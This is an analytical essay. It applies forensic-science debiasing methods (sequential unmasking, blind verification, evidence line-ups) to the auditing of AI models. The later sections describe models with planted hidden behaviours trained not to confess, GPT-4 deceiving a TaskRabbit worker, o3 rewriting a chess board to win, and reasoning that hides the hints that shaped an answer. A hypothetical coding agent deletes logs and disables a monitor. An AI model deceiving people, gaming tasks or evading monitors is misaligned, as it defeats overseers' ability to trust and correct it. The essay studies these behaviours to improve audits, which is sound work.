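LSU-E ranks information by its biasing power (how strongly it might push the expert toward a particular conclusion), its objectivity (how consistently different people would interpret it) and its relevance (how essential it is to the task). The expert examines the evidence itself first, then moves from the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information to the rest. For example, Dror and Kukucka would have the expert watch a video of an event before reading an eyewitness's account of it.

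*A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns the criteria into a worksheet. The user names a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings, and writes down how the laboratory will limit any bias. Low ratings are better, so higher numbers mean more subjectivity or irrelevance. The paper uses the Mayfield case as a worked example. The table below applies the paper's suggested ratings for each kind of information to that case.

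| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent print 17 | 1 | 3, or 5 if the print is poor | 1 | Document it first, alone |
| Mayfield's exemplar | 4 | 4 | 1 | Show it after the latent print is documented |
| The computer's ranking of candidates | 4 | 4 | 3 | Show it after the examiner has compared the candidates |
| Green's conclusion (for the verifier) | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold it |
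| Mayfield's religion and background | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold it |

The candidate list takes the most work. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that a second analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates before passing them to the examiner, who compares them without knowing their ranks or scores. She can look at the ranking afterward, but if it changes her decision, she has to document and justify the change. It is hard to see what would justify a change, since the ranking adds nothing about the two prints that she can't see for herself.

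The paper also suggests that a laboratory might set a cut-off and withhold anything rated above it, but leaves the value open. The table shows that a cut-off for biasing power would not work, because any value low enough to exclude Mayfield's religion would also exclude his exemplar. Both are rated 4. Relevance is the only criterion that separates what the examiner must eventually see from what she should never see. The other two are useful mainly for deciding the order in which she sees the remaining information.

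The ratings look more precise than the research behind them justifies. The authors write that all the studies they list for case information demonstrated its effect, but the list includes Hall and Player's experiment, which found no significant effect on decisions, and one by Langenburg and colleagues, in which specialists became more cautious after seeing earlier conclusions. A rating of 4 does not show the direction of an effect. Laboratories can reasonably use the ratings to prompt discussion, but should not treat them as measurements.

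The worked example also contains a mistake about the case. Quigley-McBride and colleagues write that the FBI's examiners knew Mayfield was on a "watch list". CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2022), a summary of the worksheet, adds that his religion might have biased them. But Green made the identification before he knew the candidate's name, so withholding Mayfield's background could have helped only in April, when the laboratory had to reconsider.

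Two people can apply the criteria sensibly and still choose different orders. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse, given a video of the child's police interview, its transcript and a statement by the suspect. Nineteen would start with the transcript, then watch the video and read the suspect's statement last. Sixteen would start with the video, then read the transcript and the statement. The researchers thought LSU-E favoured starting with the video, as the more objective record, but some respondents feared that the child's visible emotion would sway them. The respondents were not asked to use LSU-E, so the survey does not show whether training in it would produce agreement. They mostly agreed on the choice that matters more for bias, since only three would have begun with the suspect's statement.

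### The autopsy of George Floyd

Delaying information can also do harm. Freeman and Strömmer (2021) made this objection in *Re*, a letter to the journal that had published LSU-E. Their example was George Floyd, who died in 2020 after a police officer knelt on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist chose not to watch the widely seen video of the restraint before performing the autopsy. They thought that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody were a pivotal starting point for the autopsy and that the pathologist should have access to them at every stage.

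LSU-E partly addresses this objection, because it delays relevant information without withholding it. A pathologist could examine the body, record her findings, watch the video and then return to the body with new questions. According to Freeman and Strömmer, Dror and Kukucka themselves raised the Floyd case as one in which sequential unmasking might impede an investigation.

But the critics have a stronger case for autopsies than for fingerprint comparisons, because a pathologist changes the body by dissecting it, whereas an examiner can return to an untouched photograph of a latent print as often as she likes. If the pathologist watches the video only after dissecting the neck, she may learn too late that she should have dissected it differently. She should therefore see whatever she needs to plan an irreversible step before she takes it, and follow LSU-E's order when she interprets the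 findings afterward.

Freeman and Strömmer proposed an additional check, in which the investigator imagines the same physical facts with different people, for example a large Black man kneeling on the neck of a slight white woman in handcuffs. If the ruling would change, something other than the physical facts is influencing it. The check helps find biasing details and resembles the formal test of task relevance, under which an irrelevant fact does not change how probable the evidence is. But people are poor judges of what sways them, so an investigator may sincerely but wrongly believe that she would have reached the same ruling.

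### The Mayfield comparison under LSU

Green's encoding of seven minutiae before the computer search was a partial version of LSU's first step, but he was free to reinterpret five of them without explanation. LSU would have required a fuller analysis at the start and an explanation for each change. The laboratory's chosen limit on changes would have determined which ones LSU stopped.

| Limit | Five reinterpreted minutiae | Five minutiae with no counterpart on Daoud's finger |
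|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20 percent on changes | Would stop most of them | Would stop most of them |
| Additions allowed, deletions forbidden | Would stop them | Would allow them |
| Review of changes to confident judgments | Would send them to review if Green had been confident | Would allow them |

The last column assumes that Green noticed these five points only after seeing Mayfield's exemplar. If he had marked them during a full analysis, no limit on changes would have affected them. But he might well have rated them as doubtful, because so little in the latent print supported them.

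The Level 3 details would have stood out even more because Green, by his own account, looked for them only during the comparison. Every pore and dot he cited would have appeared in the record as a late addition. A reviewer could easily have seen that part of the agreement came only from observations he made while looking at Mayfield's print.

LSU might also have changed how the examiners treated the upper left of print 17. In a full analysis, Green would have addressed whether one touch had left the whole print. If he had written before the search that it had, as the Spanish examiners later concluded, he would have had to justify reversing himself when he proposed a second touch. If he had written that he was unsure, LSU would not have exposed any reversal.

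The third step, a joint reading by several examiners, might have helped most. Print 17 was so poor that if Green had recorded his confidence honestly, the procedure would probably have required a joint reading. Two or three colleagues would then have studied the upper left of the print before anyone had committed to an identification.

Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) would not have removed the ten points that really did resemble Mayfield's fingerprint, and it does not specify how much agreement is enough. It also would not have made the laboratory less confident when the Spanish police objected, although the Spanish examiners could have asked for the record of changes and used it in their argument.

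The record that LSU produces helps only if someone acts on it. In the Mayfield case, Michael Wieners noticed the problem in the upper left of the print without LSU, but he accepted Green's explanation for it.

### Case managers and evidence line-ups

LSU controls when the examiner sees the exemplar, but she may still hear about the rest of the case. Krane and colleagues therefore wanted a case manager to filter the information that reaches her. They recognized that the case manager might accidentally reveal something, and suggested that laboratories might eventually need an information "firewall" between the case manager and the examiner.

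The case manager is also the right person to fill in the worksheet, because an analyst who rates the biasing power of a confession has already read it. CSAFE's summary describes LSU-E as still effective at any point in the analyst's work, but once she has read the confession, the worksheet can only document her exposure and make her more careful.

A laboratory with a single examiner can't divide the work this way, but it can still follow the order. The examiner can document the latent print before opening the file that contains the exemplar, and software can preserve the first record, as it did in the experiment by Ulery and colleagues. Keeping case facts from a lone examiner is harder, and the police would have to leave those facts out of the request.

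Another companion measure is the evidence line-up, in which the examiner compares the latent print with the suspect's exemplar and several "fillers", prints from people known to be innocent. She doesn't know which exemplar is the suspect's, so learning of a confession can't lead her to favour it. If she picks a filler, the laboratory knows at once that she has made a mistake, whereas in ordinary casework such an error may stay hidden for years.

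Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, compared line-ups with the standard method in two experiments, on 347 undergraduates and 105 forensic science students. After a short training video, each participant judged eight latent prints, half of which came from the suspect. Some participants used the standard method and compared each latent print with the suspect's exemplar alone. Others used a line-up of the suspect's exemplar and three fillers that closely resembled the latent print, and learned of their mistake whenever they picked a filler.

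| Result | Undergraduates: suspect only | Undergraduates: line-up | Forensic students: suspect only | Forensic students: line-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the suspect when he was the source | 67.7% | 38.5% | 66.5% | 44.9% |
| Matched the suspect when he was not the source | 35.7% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Correctly reported no match | 64.3% | 26.7% | 70.1% | 37.2% |
| Picked a filler when nothing matched | n/a | 60.1% | n/a | 53.1% |

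Undergraduates were much less likely to match a print to an innocent suspect when the suspect's print was in a line-up, because most of their false matches were to fillers. The line-up did not make them more careful. When none of the prints matched, those with a line-up declared a match 73 percent of the time, about twice as often as those with only one exemplar.

A match to the suspect was therefore better evidence with a line-up. Among undergraduates, a match was 1.9 times as likely for a true source as for an innocent suspect under the standard method, and 2.9 times as likely with a line-up. Among forensic students, the ratio rose from 2.2 to 4.6. The line-up's drawbacks were fewer matches to true sources and weaker evidence of innocence, because participants rarely reported that nothing matched.

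Rath and colleagues expected the feedback about fillers to reduce overconfidence, but participants who used line-ups were more overconfident in their matches. This result counts less against line-ups than it seems to, because the measure included confident choices of fillers, which a laboratory would recognize as errors. When undergraduates were at least 91 percent confident in a match to the suspect, they were right 93 percent of the time with a line-up and 75 percent without one. Forensic students showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

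These results are weak evidence of how line-ups would affect working examiners. The students could not answer "inconclusive", and they made false matches at more than a hundred times the 0.2 percent rate of examiners in the 2025 accuracy study. At the examiners' rate, three fillers would reveal a mistake in only about one line-up in 170, though using close non-matches as fillers would reveal more. The examiner would also have to compare four exemplars instead of one.

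A line-up would probably not have prevented the misidentification of Mayfield. To work, it would have needed fillers that resembled print 17 about as closely as his finger did, and the FBI had found his finger only by searching a very large database. An examiner choosing between Mayfield's print and three less similar ones would most likely have chosen Mayfield's, and the result would have looked more convincing than the original identification. Line-ups are better suited to suspects whom detectives have found without a database search.

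### Linear ACE-V at the FBI and use elsewhere

The FBI Laboratory adopted the central element of LSU after the Mayfield error and calls its version linear ACE-V. According to the 2011 follow-up review by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, examiners must complete and document the analysis of a latent print before they look at any exemplar. They trace the print ridge by ridge, which the laboratory's managers said helps them notice signs of distortion early. If they later rely on anything that differs from the first analysis, they must document it separately.

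The FBI also requires the examiner to decide at the outset whether the latent print contains enough reliable detail to identify someone. Many other laboratories require only enough detail to make a comparison worthwhile. Ulery and colleagues saw examiners make identifications from latent prints they had first judged too poor, and the FBI's stricter standard rules these out. But a poor print can sometimes clear an innocent suspect, and an examiner who rejects it at the start loses that chance.

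Linear ACE-V resembles the 2008 version of sequential unmasking more than it resembles LSU. The rules the inspector general described set the order of the steps and require examiners to record changes, but they do not limit the changes or require examiners to state their confidence. They do not explicitly forbid circular reasoning, and they give full weight to a feature that the examiner noticed only after seeing the exemplar. The training materials contain a warning to treat any such "re-analysis" with caution. The inspector general would have preferred to see the warning in the procedures, because one of the laboratory's managers admitted that examiners with a question were more likely to consult those.

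Wieners and another unit chief told the inspector general that the linear approach "eliminates" circular reasoning. That claim is too strong, because an examiner can still find a doubtful ridge ending with the exemplar's help and count it, as long as she writes it down. *The Madrid Fingerprint Error*, a set of slides by the FBI examiner Gische, reports that the FBI reviewed earlier cases in which a computer search had led to a single identification and found no false identifications. The review is mildly reassuring about the FBI's past work, but it is not evidence for the new procedure, because the examiners in those cases had used the old method.

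Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a growing number of laboratories were using LSU but that few had published accounts of how they did it. The three accounts they cite come from the study of insects on corpses, firearms examination and bloodstain pattern analysis. *Science serving justice*, an article about forensic science in Africa, mentions that Camilleri and colleagues developed and put into use a tool for managing the risk of bias, in part by removing irrelevant case information.

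When the worksheet appeared, Quigley-McBride told CSAFE that her group hoped to find laboratories for "initial testing". The February 2025 version of CSAFE's summary explains the worksheet's purpose and steps but gives no results from casework.

Linear sequential unmasking is harder to apply at crime scenes. Dror and Kukucka want investigators to form a first impression of the scene before they hear what supposedly happened there. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a review of the literature, found it unclear how they could do this in practice. Investigators usually arrive because someone has reported a particular crime, whereas a fingerprint examiner can put off reading about the case.

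### Whether the order makes conclusions more accurate

A large laboratory uses linear ACE-V, which is good evidence that examiners can follow the order. There is also good evidence that the order of information can affect judgment. In one experiment that Otgaar and colleagues describe, students estimated the probability of a military attack from several reports. Their estimates were higher when the first report came from an expert and confirmed the threat than when it came from a friend and contradicted it. But neither finding establishes that examiners who follow LSU make fewer mistakes.

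The experiment by Ulery and colleagues can't establish this either, because it had no comparison group that saw both prints at once. Documenting the first reading did not prevent the one false identification. Dror and colleagues cited that error in support of LSU, since a limit on changes would have flagged the examiner's extensive revisions. But the same examiner also kept none of the original minutiae in 15 other comparisons, and none of those led to a false identification, so the flag would usually have been a false alarm.

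Verena Oberlader and Bruno Verschuere tested sequencing more directly, in an experiment on criminal risk assessment that they discuss in a reply to critics, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025). They asked 308 laypeople to use a standardized scoring tool to judge how likely a fictitious offender was to reoffend. One group received only the information the tool required. A second also received irrelevant information before using the tool, and a third received it afterward. The irrelevant information biased participants' final judgments equally whether they received it before or after using the tool.

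Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would exclude irrelevant information rather than postpone it. This is true, but Oberlader and Verschuere reasonably answered that psychologists who assess offenders have little guidance about what is relevant and often use irrelevant facts, so it is worth knowing whether postponing those facts helps.

A more serious objection is that the researchers told all participants the correct score after they had used the tool, so that everyone would start the final judgment from the same point. But LSU is supposed to protect the first reading of the evidence, which here was the scoring. If early exposure to irrelevant facts distorted some participants' scores, the feedback corrected the distortion before the final judgment and removed any advantage for the group that had scored the case without those facts.

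The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether sequencing protects the first reading, but it does show that a sound first reading may not protect the final conclusion. Participants who knew the correct score still let irrelevant facts move them away from it. Similarly, a fingerprint examiner who has documented the latent print well could still lower her decision threshold after hearing about a confession. Irrelevant facts must therefore be withheld from examiners even when they use LSU.

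Testing LSU directly on fingerprint examiners is difficult because false identifications are rare. Suppose researchers randomly assign examiners to LSU or to an ordinary side-by-side comparison, and LSU halves the rate of false identifications. If they use typical pairs from different people, about 0.2 percent of answers are false identifications, and they would need more than 23,000 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. If they use close non-matches that mislead 20 percent of examiners, about 200 decisions in each group would be enough. A trial with close non-matches is therefore feasible, and it would test the situation that misled Green. It should also include pairs from the same finger, to measure how many correct identifications LSU's limits on changes prevent.

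Courts may give the procedure credit before anyone has run such a trial. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony when they heard that the expert had followed procedures to reduce bias. They present this as a benefit, because the worksheet can bolster the credibility of careful examiners. But if a prosecutor tells a jury that the examiner used LSU, the jury may trust an identification more without any evidence that LSU makes identifications more accurate. Even without that evidence, a defence expert who receives the record of changes can use it to check which points of agreement the examiner saw before she was shown the suspect's print.

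## Shielding auditors of AI models from the developer's expectations

An AI audit is an investigation of an AI model or of its developer's safeguards. Auditors usually give the model questions or staged tasks and study its responses. Some test what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone hack a company. Others look for behaviour nobody asked for, such as lying, or assess the developer's safety procedures, as NPR explains in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Much of the evidence consists of transcripts of what the model wrote and did.

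A transcript can be as ambiguous as a smudged fingerprint. If a model deletes a log file during a task, it may be hiding an earlier action or just freeing disk space. The auditor may already know which explanation the developer believes. She may have read the developer's draft conclusions or heard what an earlier auditor found.

### What evaluators knew beforehand

In 2025, Anthropic drafted a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 model posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed it. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic sent METR the draft on 20 August and, soon afterward, a draft review by one of its internal teams. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model. METR's reviewers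 could therefore learn the developer's conclusion, an internal team's verdict and an earlier auditor's observations before they finished their own assessment. They agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument.

METR's task was to criticize Anthropic's argument, which required reading it, so this was not blind verification. By the National Commission on Forensic Science's test, the developer's conclusion is relevant to that task but not to judging whether a particular transcript shows a model deceiving someone. METR's reviewers had to do both kinds of work, since Anthropic also gave them sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour.

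METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model and its training, then asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. This was a good check, because an employee who had read the official answers could easily have repeated them. However, METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

Later reviewers also started from the developer's own account. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal report, so all their evidence came from the document they were assessing. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments serve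 "to confirm or provide additional evidence to claims" about safety, so an evaluator who accepts that assignment knows from the start what answer the developer hopes for.

METR had more direct access to evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text that the models produce before answering.

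Reviewers who know the expected answer can still reject it, as the Spanish examiners did with the FBI's match and METR has done with a developer's conclusion. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rejected the argument as inadequately supported. When Anthropic returned to the subject in August, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Nobody knows whether METR's reviewers would have been more critical if they had not known Anthropic's conclusions.

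The expectation behind METR's largest investigation was less clear-cut. Anthropic had stated in August that its models had not sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and it invited METR to examine the claim. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that after 11 weeks with internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

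The estimate therefore went against both the auditors' own expectation and Anthropic's formal position, which is some evidence that neither controlled the result. But by September, Anthropic itself had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, so it is hard to say which answer METR thought the company expected. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several interpretations, and expectations can influence a judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't review it blind to METR's conclusion.

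### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings.

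Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on the same risks. This will help the evaluators find problems that a draft report leaves out, but they will probably also hear what the staff think of an incident before they read the transcripts.

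Clubic adds that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. Anthropic presumably wanted this separation for confidentiality, but it also means METR has experienced researchers who have not heard the team's theories. They could serve as blind second readers if Anthropic agreed to show them the transcripts.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims:

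- OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The wording makes clear what would refute each claim, but it also shows Apollo which answers would reassure OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. This assignment could create the opposite bias, because an auditor looking for misbehaviour may be more inclined to see it in an ambiguous transcript. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of its models.

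Three former OpenAI safety researchers regard these agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. The projects are short, and the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat or talk to anyone they like. With less access, they will hear fewer of the staff's theories, but this is a poor way to prevent bias because OpenAI then chooses much of the evidence they see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that external evaluators often receive too little information, access and time to do rigorous work. Anyone who wants to shield auditors should therefore delay when they hear the developer's opinions, without reducing their access to evidence.

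Some evaluators already do the reverse and withhold information from the developer. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing an arrangement in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". This stops a developer from preparing its model for the test, but the evaluator may still know what the developer expects.

### Expectations are not the same as money

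Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in Anthropic and does not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard better than most. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it model access and usage credits. By contrast, Anthropic will pay Accenture, which it named as its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

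Ending those ties would not remove expectations. METR has no fee to lose, but it has read Anthropic's draft conclusions. A paid contractor who received unlabelled transcripts would not know which answers the client wanted, even with a fee at stake. Money can bias a particular judgment only if the auditor knows which answer would please the client, so hiding the developer's hypothesis also gives some protection against financial pressure. The protection is limited because any auditor can guess that a company about to release a model would like to hear that it is safe.

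Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions" about the pace of research, and that many of those conclusions matched his own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). An auditor who is free to disagree and to publish can still read an ambiguous chart the way the developer does because she heard the developer's reading first.

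### Searching for a planted behaviour

The closest experiments to a blind audit are games in which researchers train a model to misbehave and ask others to find out how. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave teams a model with a hidden objective and had them look for it without telling them what it was. The researchers had instilled the objective by training the model on fabricated documents about made-up biases in the system that scores a model's answers during training. METR was not surprised that auditors in this study and a related one could catch the behaviour, especially with access to the training data, because it was broad, common and easy to trigger. It thought the results were weak evidence of whether auditors would notice a rarer or subtler problem.

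The game tested whether auditors could find something without a hint, so it did not measure how far a wrong hint would mislead them. The teams also knew there was an objective to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model does not know whether there is one.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a larger test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users or a secret loyalty to a country. They instilled each behaviour through either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was told that the researchers had planted a behaviour, but not which one. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A second AI system judged whether any of the guesses was right. The researchers repeated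 this 16 times for every combination of model and investigative tool.

Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58 percent. Models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations. Marks and colleagues had also trained on documents, which is another reason not to expect similar success with a real model.

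An automated auditing program called Petri had already tested each model. One of the investigator's tools, which resembled an earlier auditor's file, let it read Petri's 50 most notable transcripts and their summaries. Access to this tool lowered the investigator's overall success slightly, to 30.9 percent, but had a much larger effect on which behaviours it found.

| Planted behaviour | Found by conversation alone | Found with Petri's transcripts available |
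|---|---|---|
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Animal welfare | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

The earlier results helped the investigator find a behaviour it usually missed, but made it miss another that it usually found. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute Petri's limited help to its test scenarios, many of which concerned high-stakes sabotage. Those scenarios may have drawn the investigator's attention to the wrong things, but reading the transcripts may also have left it less time for its own questions. Either way, seeing the earlier results first may change the audit, so an auditor should explore the model on her own before using them to look for what she missed.

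AuditBench can't show how often an investigator reports misbehaviour that isn't there, because every model has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses aren't penalised if the tenth is right. Given a normal model, the same investigator would still have to make ten accusations. The judging system also sees the right answer when it scores the guesses, so it may accept a vague guess too readily, much as an examiner may see a smudge as a ridge ending after looking at the exemplar. A line-up would test for this. The judging system would have to use the guesses to pick the planted behaviour from all 14, without being told which it was.

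### When the auditor prompts the answer

A fingerprint stays the same whatever the examiner expects, but an AI model's behaviour depends on what the auditor asks it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped that a chimpanzee named Nim would learn to communicate in signs, but when he analysed video of the training sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right ones. Earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof, until an investigation found that its trainer was unknowingly cueing it when to stop.

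Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see a similar risk in audits. OpenAI's GPT-4 became famous for trying to hire a worker on TaskRabbit and deceiving him about being a robot. The researchers say a human tester had suggested using TaskRabbit and had operated the browser for the model. The full prompts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how strongly the tester encouraged the lie.

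Expectations can also influence how a researcher classifies what a model did. In one study, researchers had models play chess against a strong program and counted how often the models cheated. OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, which is hard to explain innocently. The researchers' definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but a model that plays badly makes unexpected moves too.

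These examples are good reasons to worry, but they don't measure bias, because nobody gave the same transcripts to researchers with different expectations. The bias they suggest is also the opposite of the one a developer's safety report might create. Anthropic and OpenAI would like auditors to find little risk, whereas Summerfield and colleagues think many safety researchers are prone to see scheming because they fear it. An auditor from that community who reads a reassuring draft may therefore be biased in both directions, and there is no reason to think the two biases cancel out.

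Summerfield and colleagues reject one defence of the scheming research, that weak evidence should count because the possible harm is so great. They reply that adjusting one's assessment of the evidence to the stakes invites groupthink. They are right that the assessment should not depend on the stakes, but a company can still reasonably act on weak evidence when the stakes are high. If an auditor reports a 10 percent chance that a model tried to evade oversight, the company can decide that 10 percent is too much. If she rounds it up to "the model is scheming" without saying so, nobody can tell how much of her conclusion came from the transcript and how much from fear.

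### Hints to AI judges

AI systems now do much of the searching and judging in audits, so their own susceptibility matters. Summerfield and colleagues describe research in which models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as an answer that a person had supposedly given. The hint frequently caused models to switch to that answer, but their written reasoning acknowledged it in only 20 to 30 percent of cases. (Later in the paper, the same figure appears as the share of cases in which they failed to mention it.)

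Answering exam questions differs from judging transcripts, and a hint from a reliable person can be worth following. For auditors, the more useful finding is that a model's written reasoning can omit something that influenced its answer. An AI judge's explanation, like a human examiner's assurance, is therefore not a reliable record of whether the developer's opinion affected the verdict.

An auditor can run a fresh copy of an AI judge without the developer's hypothesis and compare the verdicts, whereas a laboratory can't make a human examiner forget a confession. Repeating this many times would show how much the hypothesis affects that judge's verdicts, but it wouldn't provide an independent second opinion, because copies of the same model are likely to share the same weaknesses.

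### Linear sequential unmasking applied to one audit

The version of linear sequential unmasking (LSU) below adapts it to an invented AI audit and is not an established procedure.

Suppose a developer asks an outside organization whether its AI coding agent tried to evade human oversight during six months of internal use. The developer's monitoring system has flagged 30 of the 600 transcripts, and the developer believes confusing instructions caused the flagged actions. The organization appoints an information manager, who will not judge any transcripts, to decide when the auditor sees each piece of information.

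| Information | Use to the auditor | When she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions, tools and permissions | Shows which actions were unauthorized | At the start |
| Flags from the monitoring system | Show where to look again | After her first reading |
| Version of the model | Shows which product the findings apply to | After her first reading |
| How the developer trained the model against misbehaviour | May explain why signs of it are missing | After her first reading |
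| The developer's explanation of the flagged actions | Supplies facts to check, mixed with opinion | After her first reading, facts before opinions |
| The developer's risk rating and earlier auditors' verdicts | None for reading a transcript | After she has submitted her conclusion |

The version tested can greatly affect the final conclusion. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. The auditor needs to know about such a difference before she applies a finding to the released model, but not while she decides whether a transcript shows an attempt to evade oversight.

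Before reading anything, the auditor writes down what would count as an attempt to evade oversight. She then reads the transcripts, which are labeled with code numbers. For each one, she marks the lines that concern her, gives the most plausible innocent explanation, judges whether the transcript meets her definition, and records her confidence. The information manager stores a dated copy.

In transcript 212, the agent deletes a log file after a failed test. The auditor records a possible attempt at concealment, with 60 percent confidence. The manager then reveals that a maintenance script had told the agent to delete all logs older than an hour. The auditor checks the script, lowers her estimate to 5 percent and records why. In transcript 340, the agent switches off a monitor, and the developer's only explanation is that the agent was probably confused. If she lowers her estimate here too,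 anyone reading the record will see that she learned only the developer's opinion and no new fact. Under the strictest limits on changing recorded judgments, another auditor would have to review any change to a judgment she had rated as confident.

A second auditor reads a sample of the transcripts without seeing the first auditor's results. The sample has to include transcripts that the first auditor considered harmless, so that the second auditor can't infer the first's answers.

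Finally, the manager mixes in transcripts from models without the suspected trait. If the developer fears that a round of training taught the agent to evade oversight, the manager can run a version from before that round on the same tasks. If an auditor finds as much evasion in the earlier version, the training probably didn't cause it. She may be reading too much into ordinary mistakes, or the agent may have already been evading oversight before that round.

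| Step | Source in forensic science | Status in AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| Sort the information | LSU-E worksheet | Transposed here |
| Record a first reading | LSU | Transposed here. Summerfield and colleagues propose the related practice of registering an analysis in advance |
| Reveal the hypothesis late | LSU-E | Transposed here. METR sought witnesses who had not seen their employer's answers |
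| Log and limit changes | LSU | Transposed here |
| Give a second auditor no results | Blind verification | Transposed here |
| Mix in models without the trait | Evidence line-up | Summerfield and colleagues propose control conditions. Hiding which models are the controls is transposed here |

### Where the analogy weakens

The procedure protects the reading of existing transcripts, but auditors often produce their own by choosing what to ask, and their expectations can influence that choice. An auditor who expects a safe model may stop after 20 harmless answers, while one who expects deception may rephrase the question until she gets a lie. Both could record their first readings perfectly and still give a misleading account of the model. The auditor who asks the questions should fix them and a stopping point in advance, and someone who doesn't know why she chose them should read the answers.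 She should also explore further, and can report those results separately with the number of attempts.

Withholding the developer's knowledge can also make an audit miss rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation out of 10,000. An auditor who reads 1,000 random conversations has a chance of

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}\approx 9.5\%$$

of seeing it even once. If the developer knows a situation that triggers the behaviour one time in 20, she is more than 99 percent likely to see it in 100 tests of that situation. No plausible reduction in bias would compensate for losing that information. The auditor needs the hint, but she can explore the model first without it. A different reader can then judge the transcripts from the targeted tests.

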